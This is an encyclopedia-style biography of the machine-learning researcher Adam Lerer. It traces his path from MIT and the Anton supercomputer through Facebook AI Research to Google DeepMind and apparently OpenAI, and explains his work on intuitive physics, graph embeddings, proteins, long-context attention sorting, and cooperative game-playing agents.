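# Adam Lerer: a career from Facebook AI Research to Google DeepMind

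## Education, employers and the move to Google DeepMind

Adam Lerer is a machine-learning researcher whose published work comes mostly from FAIR, the AI research laboratory of Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. The best-known result is Cicero, an agent that played Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and negotiation, at a human level in 2022. Before FAIR, Lerer earned two degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote software for a supercomputer that simulates molecules. By October 2023 Lerer had moved to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the same name later appears in the credits of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

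Lerer's employers are easier to establish than the dates he worked for them. A speaker's biography from the conference organiser RE•WORK, apparently written in 2016, lists his degrees and two employers but gives no start or end dates. His own publication list covers selected papers from 2006 to 2022. His entry in dblp, a computer-science bibliography, runs from 2009 to 2023 but lacks several papers on his list, including Cicero. Most of the dates therefore have to come from papers, which can appear years after an author has left the job where the work was done.

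### MIT, linked data and surveys by phone

Lerer earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and physics from MIT, according to RE•WORK, and then a Master of Engineering in computer science there. Both subjects suited his next work, simulating molecules, which requires knowledge of each.

The earliest entry on Lerer's list is a 2006 paper on Tabulator, written with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and six other co-authors. Tabulator was a browser for the Semantic Web, Berners-Lee's plan for putting data online in a form that programs can combine. On the Semantic Web a fact has three parts (this person, works at, that university), and each part can be a web address that leads to further facts, possibly on someone else's server. Ordinary browsers are of little use for this data because it has no pages to display. Tabulator let a user start from one item and expand its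 relations in an outline, fetching more data as needed. The user could then select a pattern in the outline and see every match in a table, map or calendar. The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so Lerer's position as seventh of eight doesn't show what he contributed.

Open Data Kit came next, a set of free tools for organisations that collect information where computers and connections are scarce. An aid group or clinic designs a form, and a field worker fills it in on a mobile phone, adding a photograph or location if the form requires one. When the phone has a connection, it sends the answers to a server, which gathers them for analysis. This replaces paper forms that somebody has to type up. dblp lists two short publications on the project from 2009 and a full conference paper from 2010. Lerer is the second of six authors on the 2010 paper.

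All of that requires a phone that can run the software. A second paper from 2010, with Lerer as first author and Molly Ward and the MIT computer scientist Saman Amarasinghe as co-authors, dealt with people who had only an ordinary phone. It evaluated different designs of interactive voice response calls for rural users with no training. In these calls, as in automated telephone menus, a recorded voice asks a question and the person answers by pressing a key or speaking. This is a harder test than it may sound, because first-time users have to guess conventions that people who grew up with telephone menus have already learned.

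Lerer's papers with Berners-Lee and Amarasinghe, both of MIT, suggest that he was a student there for at least part of the time between 2006 and 2010. However, he could have co-written them without being enrolled, and the biography gives no date for either of his degrees.

### D. E. Shaw Research and the Anton supercomputer

Lerer has no papers listed on dblp from 2011 to 2015. He worked at D. E. Shaw Research, a private computational biochemistry laboratory, sometime in or around those years. According to RE•WORK, he developed "software and algorithms for Anton", a supercomputer built only for molecular dynamics.

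Molecular dynamics simulates molecules atom by atom. The program stores a position and a velocity for every atom, for example in a protein and the water around it. It adds up the forces on each atom, which come from chemical bonds that act like springs, short-range attraction and repulsion, and the electrical force between charges. It uses Newton's second law to calculate each atom's acceleration, moves every atom a very small distance, and then computes the forces again.

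Atoms in a bond vibrate so fast that each step of a simulation can cover only a few femtoseconds, or millionths of a billionth of a second, before the simulation goes wrong. A protein may take a thousandth of a second to change shape, which is 500 billion steps at two femtoseconds each. The steps have to run in order because each one starts from the positions the last one produced. A thousand ordinary computers therefore cannot easily make one molecule's simulation a thousand times longer, though they can simulate a thousand molecules side by side. Anton shortens the time each step takes to compute, using chips whose circuits compute forces between pairs of atoms directly and fast links between the chips. *David E. Shaw, Ph.D*, a profile of the laboratory's chief scientist by the drug company Relay Therapeutics, says the machine made it possible to study structural changes on time scales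 "far in excess of those previously accessible".

Two papers connect Lerer to this work. The first, from 2014, presented Anton 2, the successor machine, and its title refers to gains in both "performance and programmability". These aims conflict. A circuit that can do only one calculation does it very fast, but biochemists keep inventing new ways to model a force, and a machine that cannot run them becomes outdated. Lerer is one of the paper's many authors, and the author list does not show who did which part of the work.

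Lerer probably contributed more to the second paper, *The u-series* (2020), which lists Lerer second of seven authors. It deals with the electrical force, the hardest one to compute. The energy between two charges falls off only as 1/*r*, where *r* is the distance between them, so a program cannot simply ignore distant atoms. But going through every pair would take too long, because 25,000 atoms make more than 300 million pairs at every step. The usual solution is to split 1/*r* into a near part, which fades quickly and needs only neighbouring pairs, and a smooth far part, which the program can compute on a coarse grid.

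The u-series is a new way to make that split. It builds the far part out of Gaussians, the bell-shaped curves of statistics, each wider than the last by a fixed ratio:

1/*r* ≈ *w*₁ exp(−*r*²/2*s*₁²) + *w*₂ exp(−*r*²/2*s*₂²) + …

Here the *s* are the widths and the *w* are weights. The near part is whatever the Gaussians leave over at short range. Because *r*² = *x*² + *y*² + *z*², a three-dimensional Gaussian is the product of three one-dimensional Gaussians, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the decomposition "separable". The function 1/*r* lacks this property. Separability makes the calculation faster because the machine can spread each charge along *x*, then *y*, then *z*, instead of over a cube of grid points. If the curve is 20 grid points wide, this takes 60 multiplications per point instead of 8,000. The three passes also suit a machine made of many chips in a grid, since each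 pass needs data from only one row of chips.

This paper came out in the *Journal of Chemical Physics* in 2020, at least four years after Lerer had left for Facebook, so publication dates are an unreliable guide to the whole chronology.

### Facebook AI Research

For the same reason, the Anton 2 paper cannot show that Lerer was still at D. E. Shaw Research in 2014. There is firmer evidence for when Lerer joined FAIR. It was after Facebook set up the laboratory in December 2013 and before March 2016, when Lerer's first machine-learning paper in dblp, on predicting whether towers of toy blocks will fall, appeared as a preprint. Lerer probably joined some months before the preprint, given how long such a project takes.

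The only job title on record for Lerer is "Research Engineer", given by RE•WORK. The biography lists his fields as distributed neural network training (spreading the training of one system over many machines), computer vision, "visual common sense" and graph embeddings. A graph here is a network of linked items, and an embedding represents each item as a list of numbers so that related items have related numbers. PyTorch-BigGraph, Lerer's system for computing embeddings of very large graphs, did not come out until 2019.

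That year, Lerer was also fourth of 21 authors on the main paper about PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. PyTorch runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, so researchers can write and debug a network like any other code, and it keeps track of what it needs for training.

By then Lerer's research had shifted mainly to games and to agents that interact with other agents, work that relies on neural networks, reinforcement learning and self-play. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training changes gradually so that the output gets closer to what the trainer wants. In reinforcement learning, the system learns from rewards instead of being given the right answers. It tries actions, and training makes the ones that led to more reward more likely. The system learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or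 a probability for each action, in every situation. In self-play, an agent practises a game by playing with or against copies of itself.

Where self-play ought to end up is an equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. If *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s average reward, π*ᵢ that player's policy and π*₋ᵢ the policies of everyone else, the condition is

*u*ᵢ(π*ᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) for every player *i* and every alternative policy πᵢ.

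In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each throw a third of the time. A player who does this cannot lose on average against any opponent. That guarantee holds when two players have opposed interests, but not when there are more players or they can gain from each other. Those games can have many equilibria, and an agent may learn one while its partners follow another.

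Much of Lerer's published work from this period was with Alexander Peysakhovich and Noam Brown, each of whom has about a dozen joint works with Lerer in dblp. From 2017, Lerer and Peysakhovich studied how agents can cooperate without being exploited. Brown had already built poker programs that beat top professionals when he and Lerer began working together in 2018, first on poker methods, then on the cooperative card game Hanabi and on Diplomacy. Some of Lerer's last work at Meta applied neural networks to proteins, a return to the molecular research of the Anton years.

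Papers do not give job titles, so any rise in Lerer's rank after 2016 has to be inferred from the credits. His list marks a 2022 protein paper as jointly supervised with Alexander Rives, which is a senior researcher's role. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Cicero, names Lerer as one of four corresponding authors, the people who answer for a paper after publication.

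### Google DeepMind, and probably OpenAI

The evidence for Lerer's move from Meta to Google DeepMind is one footnote in a preprint dated 4 October 2023. The note beside his name reads "Currently at Google DeepMind". The preprint, *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias in Long Context Language Models* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2023), proposed a way to help language models find a relevant passage in a long text. Peysakhovich had also left Meta, for the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures.

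The footnote is good evidence because it comes from Lerer, but it gives no role or starting date. *Science* published the Cicero paper in November 2022 with Lerer among the Meta authors, and a version of Lerer's website that already includes Cicero mentions recent work with Meta's protein team. Lerer therefore most likely moved in the eleven months or so before the footnote. The employer's name does not narrow this range much, because Google created Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, and someone who had joined either one that winter would have used the new name by October.

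The paper also gives no hint of what Lerer did at Google. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested four small open-source models based on Meta's Llama 2 and three models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but none from Google. Both gave private email addresses, and they said neither had access to one of the OpenAI models they wanted to test. The work looks like a side project by two old colleagues.

Lerer's stay at Google DeepMind seems to have been short. OpenAI's undated list of contributors to o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, includes an Adam Lerer under reasoning research. OpenAI first released o1 as a preview in September 2024. The name also appears among the research contributors in *Introducing GPT‑4.5*, OpenAI's 27 February 2025 announcement of a large chat model.

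Neither list gives a biography or former employer, so the name alone does not prove that this is the same Adam Lerer. But several of his former co-authors are also listed, which makes a coincidence unlikely. Noam Brown is one of the foundational contributors to o1, and his website says he researches multi-step reasoning, self-play and multi-agent AI at OpenAI, which is close to his work with Lerer at FAIR. The o1 list also includes Alexander Wei, another Cicero author, and Luke Metz, who wrote a paper with Lerer in 2020. Natalia Gimelshein, a co-author of the PyTorch paper, is in the credits for GPT-4.5.

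The wording of the o1 page suggests that these credits reflect employment at OpenAI. Below the names, OpenAI thanks "every OpenAI team member not explicitly mentioned above", which implies that the people listed are team members too, and it thanks outside testers and Microsoft separately. If this is the same Lerer, as it very probably is, he moved from Google DeepMind to OpenAI between October 2023 and February 2025, most likely before o1 came out.

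The latest dated record of Lerer is the GPT-4.5 credit, from February 2025. As of a February 2026 update, dblp lists no paper by Lerer after the 2023 preprint, which is unremarkable for someone at a company that publishes little of its research. The credit cannot establish where Lerer works at the end of 2026, nor can the Google DeepMind footnote, which is older.

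## Research outside games: block towers, graphs, proteins and long documents

Lerer's projects outside games have little subject matter in common, but several required working around a shortage, such as too few photographs of falling blocks or too little memory for a graph with billions of nodes. These workarounds are often the most interesting part of the research.

### Predicting whether a tower will fall

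Most people can glance at a stack of toy blocks and guess whether it will stay up, without doing any mechanics. Psychologists call this ability intuitive physics. In 2013, the cognitive scientist Peter Battaglia and colleagues explored one possible explanation, that people run a rough simulation of the scene in their heads. In *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example*, Lerer, Gross and Fergus (2016) instead trained a neural network to predict directly from a picture whether the blocks would stay up, with no physics built in.

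A network like this needs many thousands of examples, far more than is practical to stack by hand. So Lerer and his colleagues embedded Torch, a machine-learning library, in Unreal Engine 4, a video-game engine that simulates physics and draws realistic scenes. The program built 180,000 towers of two, three or four coloured blocks, half of them stable, and recorded what happened to each. It varied the camera position, lighting and background at random so the network could not rely on any of them. The researchers set aside 12,288 towers for testing.

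They also made four wooden cubes, painted them, and filmed 493 real towers. A white pole held the top block steady until filming began, when someone quickly pulled the pole away. They used the pole for stable towers too, so that its presence wouldn't reveal which towers would fall.

The network receives one image of the tower before anything moves and outputs the probability that the tower will fall. PhysNet, the researchers' own design, also predicts where the blocks will be. For each pixel of a coarse 56 × 56 image, it gives the probabilities of background and of each of the four block colours after 0, 1, 2 and 4 seconds. Predicting the blocks' positions is harder, because a network could learn which towers are unstable without learning which way they topple.

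PhysNet was right about 89.1% of the simulated towers and 66.7% of the real ones, where guessing gives 50%. A standard image classifier, GoogLeNet, scored 86.5% and 69.0%. With only 493 real towers, each real-world figure has a standard error of about two points, which is too large to tell which network was better on real blocks. Earlier training on ordinary photographs made a clearer difference. Without it, GoogLeNet did just as well on simulated towers but fell to 59.2% on real ones, because the simulator could not teach it to interpret real photographs.

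The predicted pictures are harder to judge. PhysNet's final block positions overlapped the true ones by 75.4% on the paper's measure, but predicting no movement at all scores 72.0%. Scoring the probabilities instead of the single best guess distinguishes the predictions better, and PhysNet did far better than any baseline on that measure.

To test whether PhysNet had learned some physics or memorised towers, Lerer and colleagues trained it on towers of two and three blocks only, then tested it on four. It was right 77.3% of the time in simulation, compared with 84.7% when its training included four-block towers. They also slid a grey patch across the images and found that the prediction changed mainly when the patch covered an unstable joint or a block that was holding the tower up. These results are good evidence against memorising, but they are also what one would expect if the network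 had learned only a little physics, such as how to spot a bad overhang.

Ten people took the same test after practicing on 50 towers with feedback. PhysNet beat the best of them on simulated towers and roughly tied with them on real ones, where "human-level" meant being right about two times in three. The network needed about 168,000 training towers to reach that level.

Other researchers still use Lerer's photographs. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, showed some of them to five models that accept both images and text. Only GPT-4V and Claude 3 did better than guessing, and only slightly, while people averaged 65.6%. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 10,000 simulated towers. It reached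 94% to 97% on new simulated towers, depending on the training method, but at most 60% on 100 of the photographs. The gap between simulated and real blocks that PhysNet showed in 2016 therefore remained a decade later, at least for small models.

### IntPhys and the test of impossible events

A block tower tests only one kind of physical knowledge. Lerer was fourth of seven authors on a broader test, IntPhys, whose method comes from research on infants. Babies tend to look longer at an event that should be impossible, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and psychologists take this as a sign of surprise. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) applied the same idea to computer vision in *IntPhys 2019*. A system processes a video and returns a plausibility score, which should be lower if the video shows something impossible.

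IntPhys covers three principles: objects do not pop in and out of existence, they keep their shape, and they move along continuous paths. The videos come in sets of four. In the simplest set, a screen rises to hide one or two objects and then drops to reveal one or two. The video is possible if the number of objects stays the same and impossible if it changes. All four videos are built from the same frames, so a system can't judge a video from any single frame and has to remember what was behind the screen.

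Riochet and colleagues trained two networks on 15,000 videos of possible events. The networks predicted where objects would appear in a later frame, and a large gap between prediction and reality counted as implausible. A video's score was the score of its worst moment:

plausibility(video) = min over frames *t* of plausibility(frame *t*, given earlier frames)

When an object vanished in plain view, the better network ranked the possible videos above the impossible ones in over 90% of sets, but it did no better than chance when the object vanished behind a screen. People did better on hidden events, though their error rates were still 30% for vanishing objects and 47% for broken paths.

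That original test is now too easy. V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, scores 98.3% on it. The model learns by predicting an internal summary of the missing parts of ordinary videos, rather than their pixels. The 2025 paper *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* concluded that this kind of general training can produce intuitive physics without any built-in knowledge of objects.

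The next test cast doubt on that conclusion. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) replaced the plain scenes with photorealistic ones, often with a moving camera, and hid objects for longer. V-JEPA 2, the successor model, scored 57.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6%, while people scored 96.4%. The model scores are slightly inflated, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run.

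A model might have the knowledge but score low because the test fails to bring it out. Researchers check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers. Probes have found some knowledge, but not much. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports probe accuracies of roughly 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2 for a range of video models, including video generators. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) got about 58% from V-JEPA 2.

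Hristov and colleagues also raised the more serious problem that prediction error may not measure surprise at all. This problem goes back to the original IntPhys. They simulated a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or a hole. In each case, the ball then either stopped at platform height or kept falling. A model that understood the scene should make larger errors when the ball fell through the platform or stopped over the hole, since both are impossible. In both cases, however, V-JEPA 2 made larger errors on average when the ball stopped. Its errors seem to reflect the difficulty of predicting a stop, whether or not there was anything to stop the ball.

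Averaging the error over a whole video can also mislead. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) compared the usual average with the error at the place and time of the impossible event. For an early version of a small V-JEPA model, the two disagreed on 28.7% of video pairs. Sometimes the model got the answer right because of errors in a part of the picture where nothing impossible happened. These results make a high score on an IntPhys-style test weaker evidence of physical understanding than it seemed in 2018. The low scores on IntPhys 2 come from video models and from chat models released by mid-2025, so they do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

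### PyTorch-BigGraph

*PyTorch-BigGraph* (Lerer, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for computing embeddings of graphs as large as Facebook's graph of users, pages and posts, which at the time had over two billion users and more than a trillion links. Lerer was first and corresponding author. The system runs on PyTorch, and Facebook released the code publicly.

Once each item in the graph, or node, has its list of numbers, a company can use the lists to suggest a friend or a product, or to guess a missing fact. Training starts from random numbers. The system takes a real link, say from Ann to a band she follows, and makes a false one by swapping in a random node at one end. It then adjusts the numbers so that the real link scores higher than the false one by at least a margin λ. Written as a penalty to reduce, with *f* for the score, that is

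penalty = max(0, λ − *f*(real link) + *f*(false link))

Each kind of link can have its own rule for comparing nodes. One such rule adds the relation's list of numbers to the first node's list, so that Paris plus "is the capital of" should be close to France.

The first obstacle is memory. A billion nodes with 100 numbers each, at four bytes a number, take up 400 GB, and the machines in the paper had 256 GB. PyTorch-BigGraph splits the nodes into partitions, for example 16 partitions of 25 GB each. It then sorts the links into buckets according to the partitions at their two ends. A link from partition 3 to partition 7 goes in bucket (3, 7), and 16 partitions make 256 buckets. The system trains on one bucket at a time, so it needs only two partitions in memory, or 50 GB, and keeps the rest on disk.

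The order of the buckets matters because an embedding's numbers have meaning only in relation to other embeddings. If the system trained partitions 1 and 2 together, and 3 and 4 together, it would get two sets of embeddings that each work on their own but share no orientation, like two accurate street maps with north in different places. So every bucket after the first has to include a partition that has already had some training.

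Splitting the graph also lets several machines train at once. One can train on bucket (1, 2) while another trains on (3, 4), because the two buckets share no nodes. A central server tracks which partitions are in use. With 16 partitions, up to eight machines can train at the same time.

False links are the other bottleneck. Training works better with many of them for each real link, but fetching a new random node for every one takes up most of the time. Lerer and colleagues therefore reused nodes. The system takes 50 real links, which have 50 sources and 50 destinations, and adds 50 random nodes to each side. It then pairs each of the original 50 sources with all 100 candidate destinations, and each of the original 50 destinations with all 100 candidate sources. Of the resulting 10,000 pairs, 100 are the real links, each counted twice, which leaves 9,900 false links from only 200 nodes. The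 pairs can all be scored by matrix multiplication, which modern processors do very efficiently.

Mixing the two sorts of candidate also discourages the system from scoring nodes by popularity alone. Popular nodes appear often in real links, so a system that drew only random nodes could score well just by ranking popular ones higher. If it drew only from real links, rare nodes would hardly ever appear in false links, and the system could give them high scores without penalty. By default, half the candidates come from each source.

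The largest experiments used Freebase, a public collection of facts with 121 million nodes and 2.7 billion links, and a Twitter graph of 42 million users and 1.5 billion follows. To measure accuracy, Lerer and colleagues hid some links and had the system rank the true node among other candidates. First place scores 1, second place ½ and third place ⅓, and the average score is called the mean reciprocal rank.

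| Graph | Machines | Partitions | Peak memory (GB) | Training time (hours) | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase | 1 | 1 | 59.6 | 30 | 0.170 |
| Freebase | 1 | 16 | 6.8 | 40 | 0.174 |
| Freebase | 8 | 16 | 15.0 | 7.7 | 0.163 |
| Twitter | 1 | 1 | 95.1 | 18.0 | 0.136 |
| Twitter | 1 | 16 | 10.2 | 23.8 | 0.136 |
| Twitter | 8 | 16 | 20.4 | 3.4 | 0.137 |

Freebase's embeddings take 48.5 GB, so holding two of 16 partitions in memory should take about 6 GB, close to the measured peak of 6.8 GB. Partitioning slows training on one machine because the system keeps moving partitions to and from disk. Using eight machines more than recovered the lost time, with slightly lower accuracy on Freebase and no loss on Twitter.

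PyTorch-BigGraph's accuracy was good compared with other systems, but not always the best. On a graph of the blogging site LiveJournal, it had a higher mean reciprocal rank than DeepWalk, an established method, and used about a third of the memory. On a small Freebase sample, it scored below the best published result, which used much longer lists of numbers. Training with ComplEx, one of the more elaborate rules for comparing nodes, also became unstable when spread over several partitions and machines.

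According to the paper's abstract, the system can embed graphs with "trillions of edges", or links. The largest graph in its experiments had under three billion. The design should extend to much larger graphs, where Lerer and his co-authors expected the biggest gains, but the published results do not show this.

### Proteins

By 2021 Lerer was working on molecules again, as the second of four authors on *CryoDRGN2*. The paper concerns cryo-electron microscopy, a way of finding a protein's shape. A laboratory freezes many copies of the protein in a thin layer of ice and photographs them with a beam of electrons. The beam has to be weak to avoid destroying the protein, so the pictures are extremely noisy. Each one is a flat projection of a molecule frozen at an unknown angle.

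The problem is circular, because the angles would let researchers combine the pictures into a three-dimensional shape, but they start with neither the angles nor a shape from which to work them out. The subtitle calls the method "ab initio", meaning that it starts from the images without a known structure to guide it, and "neural", because a neural network represents the shape. The subtitle also specifies "real" images, which matters because simulated ones are usually cleaner.

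Lerer and Alexander Rives jointly supervised the second biology paper, *Learning inverse folding from millions of predicted structures* (2022). A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Predicting the shape from the chain is called the folding problem. Inverse folding means looking for a chain that would fold into a given shape, which is what someone designing a new protein needs to do.

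To learn this, a network needs pairs of shapes and chains. Biologists know the chains of far more proteins than they know shapes for, because finding a shape in the laboratory takes much longer than reading a chain. The paper's solution is to use a program to predict millions of shapes from known chains, and train on those. The block-tower project similarly used a simulator to supply examples that nobody could collect by hand. In inverse folding, though, the predicted shape is only the input, and the network learns to output a real chain. An error in a predicted shape makes the input somewhat misleading, but it does not teach the network a chain that never existed.

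### Attention sorting

The 2023 preprint with Alexander Peysakhovich dealt with language models that read long inputs. People often give such a model many documents followed by a question, and have it find the answer in them. Earlier research had shown that models often miss the answer when it is in one of the middle documents.

Peysakhovich and Lerer wanted a test that no model could pass from memory. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 500 invented people, such as an Argentine economist who supports the football club Racing. Each biography contained the answers to two simple questions, for instance where the person was born. In the test, called SynthWiki, they placed the right biography at random among others. An input of 30,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, holds about 180 biographies. All the models became less accurate as the input grew. Anthropic's two models lost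 the least accuracy, while that of some small open models nearly collapsed.

To see why, Lerer and his co-author looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. The open models gave the most weight to whatever came last. This makes sense for models trained on ordinary text, where the previous few sentences are usually the most useful for predicting the next word. But the right biography still got more attention than a wrong one in the same position, so the models had partly found the answer but failed to use it.

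The remedy is to sort the documents by attention before the model answers. The model first produces one token of its answer. The program adds up the attention that each document received, sorts the documents so that the one with the most comes last, and discards the token. After one or more rounds, the model answers from the sorted documents. Several rounds can help because a document near the beginning may move only to the middle in the first sort, where it can receive more attention in the next round.

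One small model specially trained to answer questions from long texts had matched Claude 2, then Anthropic's leading model, by the second round and gained little after that. Two other models kept improving for up to five rounds and more than doubled their accuracy at 30,000 tokens. The match with Claude 2 is approximate because the commercial models were tested on only 100 questions. Each round also requires the model to process all the documents again, because reordering them changes its calculations throughout.

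Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledged that SynthWiki is an easy test in one respect, because the wrong biographies are about unrelated people, whereas a real search tends to return documents that are nearly right. A document with a false answer to the question could receive a lot of attention, and sorting would then move it to the best position. The method also doesn't suit a text whose parts have to stay in order. Peysakhovich and Lerer thought that training the model together with its search system would probably work better than rearranging documents afterwards.

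## Agents that learn to cooperate with partners

Cooperation can fail because one partner is tempted to cheat, or because two willing partners have different habits. Lerer worked on both problems at FAIR. In 2017 he studied cheating with Alexander Peysakhovich, who has a doctorate in behavioural economics from Harvard, according to his website. In 2018 the two studied partners with different habits. From 2019 Lerer worked with Jakob Foerster and Hengyuan Hu, also at FAIR, mostly on Hanabi.

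### Cooperating without being exploited

In a social dilemma, each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do badly if both are selfish. In the game Coins, for example, two players move around a board of 25 squares collecting coins, each of which has one player's colour. A player earns a point for picking up any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. The table gives average scores for agents trained to be cooperative or selfish, with the row player's score first.

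| | Cooperative partner | Selfish partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative player** | 68, 68 | −56, 109 |
| **Selfish player** | 109, −56 | 2, 2 |

A player scores higher by being selfish, whether the partner cooperates (109 points instead of 68) or is also selfish (2 instead of −56). But two selfish players get only 2 points each, when they could have had 68 each by cooperating.

A well-known answer is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. This works when each move is labeled "cooperate" or "defect". In Coins, cooperating takes many steps around a board, and no single step has a label. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) built a version of tit-for-tat for such games in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. They contributed equally and chose the order of their names at random.

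Their agent learns two policies by self-play. For the selfish policy, each copy's reward is its own points. For the cooperative policy, it is both players' points added together. In a real game the agent starts out cooperative and watches its partner. When the partner makes a move *a* instead of the cooperative move *c*, the agent estimates what the partner gained:

gain = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *c*)

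Here *Q* is the total reward the partner can expect after making that move in situation *s*, if both players cooperate from then on. The agent estimates *Q* by simulating many copies of the game, half starting with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative one.

The agent keeps a running total of these gains. When the total passes a threshold, it plays selfishly just long enough for the partner to lose more than α times the total, where α is greater than 1. Then it resets the total to zero and cooperates again. Suppose α is 2 and the partner has gained one point by stealing a coin. Over a 500-step game, mutual cooperation is worth 66 points more than mutual selfishness, or about 0.13 points per step, so a punishment of about 16 steps would be enough.

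This agent averaged 63 points in Coins when paired with a copy of itself, nearly as many as two pure cooperators. It averaged −14 against a selfish partner, much better than a pure cooperator's −56. Its partners scored 65 if they cooperated and 32 if they were selfish, so selfishness was no longer the better strategy.

Judging moves by their value was essential. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried an agent that turned selfish permanently the first time its partner made an unexpected move. It scored 2 points with a copy of itself, no better than a selfish agent, because it treated harmless differences between cooperative agents, such as taking different routes to the same coin, as cheating.

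The tit-for-tat agent also worked in a version of the video game Pong in which a player gained one point for scoring and the opponent lost two, so the players did best together if neither scored. Two copies of the agent lost about 2 points each per game, compared with 7 for two selfish agents. In another experiment, a new agent rewarded only for its own points learned Coins from scratch with a fixed partner. It learned to steal from a partner that always cooperated but to cooperate with the tit-for-tat agent.

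Ordinary self-play is unlikely to discover a strategy like tit-for-tat. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried it on a simple repeated dilemma, with agents that remembered the previous round, which is all the memory tit-for-tat needs. The agents learned to cooperate reliably only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that cheating gave no advantage.

The method has its own drawbacks. The simulations are slow, and the agent has to know its partner's rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich also defined cooperation as maximising the total score, which is reasonable in a symmetric game but not in one where the highest total leaves one player with almost nothing.

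In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) removed the need for the agent to see what its partner does by having it look only at its own rewards. The agent calculates what it should earn with a cooperative partner and with a selfish one, and sets a threshold between the two. It cooperates while its earnings are above the threshold and plays selfishly otherwise. The main test was a fishing game on a lake where neither player could see the other's side. Young fish were worth 1 point, but if a player left them alone, they swam across and grew into fish worth 3 points to the other player. The agent cooperated with partners that spared the young fish and soon stopped cooperating with those that did not.

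This approach can fail when outcomes depend heavily on luck. In a risky version of Pong, when a player scored, the opponent lost 20 points one time in ten, instead of 2 points every time. The average harm is the same, but a victim may take a long time to notice it. In games of 1,000 steps, selfish partners exploited this agent and earned more than cooperative ones did. The tit-for-tat agent did much better because it judges a move by its expected effects.

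### Learning a group's conventions

Even when nobody gains by cheating, self-play can produce an agent that can't work with partners it didn't train with. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and self-play reaches one or the other by chance. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) showed this with groups of ten simulated drivers, who earned a point for reaching a destination and lost five for hitting each other. In 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right. Each group did well by itself, but a driver moved into a group with the opposite rule did much worse.

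Their solution was to show the learner a few examples of how the existing group behaves. Training then maximises

reward in self-play + λ × Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

where the sum covers the examples, each consisting of a situation *s* and the action *a* that a member of the group took in it. The second term favours policies that make those actions likely, and λ sets how much it counts. Twenty examples, two from each driver, were enough for the learner to pick the right side of the road. That is far too few to learn driving by imitation, but self-play already teaches driving, and the examples only have to tip it towards one of two rules.

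Languages are conventions too, and there are more of them to choose from. In the next test, a speaker knew which of three landmarks was the goal and had to direct a listener there by choosing from 20 meaningless symbols. With a different symbol for each landmark, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages, and agents trained separately could not understand each other. A fairly small number of examples solved this problem as well. Imitation alone would have been enough for the speaker, which only had to learn three symbols, but not for the listener.

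Examples can also lead self-play to a convention that it would not find on its own. In Stag Hunt, a player can gather plants for 1 point each or join the other player in catching a stag, which earns each of them 5. A player who reaches the stag alone gets nothing, so hunting rarely earns points early in training, and ordinary self-play never learned to do it. With a moderate number of examples from hunters, self-play often learned to hunt.

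The examples make success more likely but don't guarantee it. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) describes them as enlarging the set of starting points from which self-play reaches the existing convention. The method also assumes that the group has a stable convention and that someone has recorded the group following it.

### Search in Hanabi

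Hanabi depends on conventions more than most games because the players can say so little. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game. Players see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Good players therefore infer more from a hint than its literal content, for example that the card is safe to play now.

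Lerer explained the choice of a cooperative game to *Fortune*: "There's no games left at least in terms of competitive games" (Vanian, 2019, *Facebook's A.I. Masters the Card Game Hanabi*). He also compared the problem to self-driving cars, which must communicate their intentions and interpret other drivers' actions.

*Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) adds search to a policy that all the players know, called the blueprint. The searching player keeps a list of every hand it could be holding. Each time its partner moves, it crosses out the hands for which the blueprint would have chosen a different move. To choose its own move, it samples hands from the list and simulates many games for each possible move, with everyone following the blueprint afterwards. It then makes the move with the best average score.

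If both players search, neither is following the blueprint, and each would misread the other's moves. To avoid this, each player must rerun the other's search for every hand that might have led to the observed move. There can be nearly ten million such hands, so the players agree beforehand on a maximum number. When there are more possible hands than that, a player uses the blueprint until further hints have ruled enough of them out.

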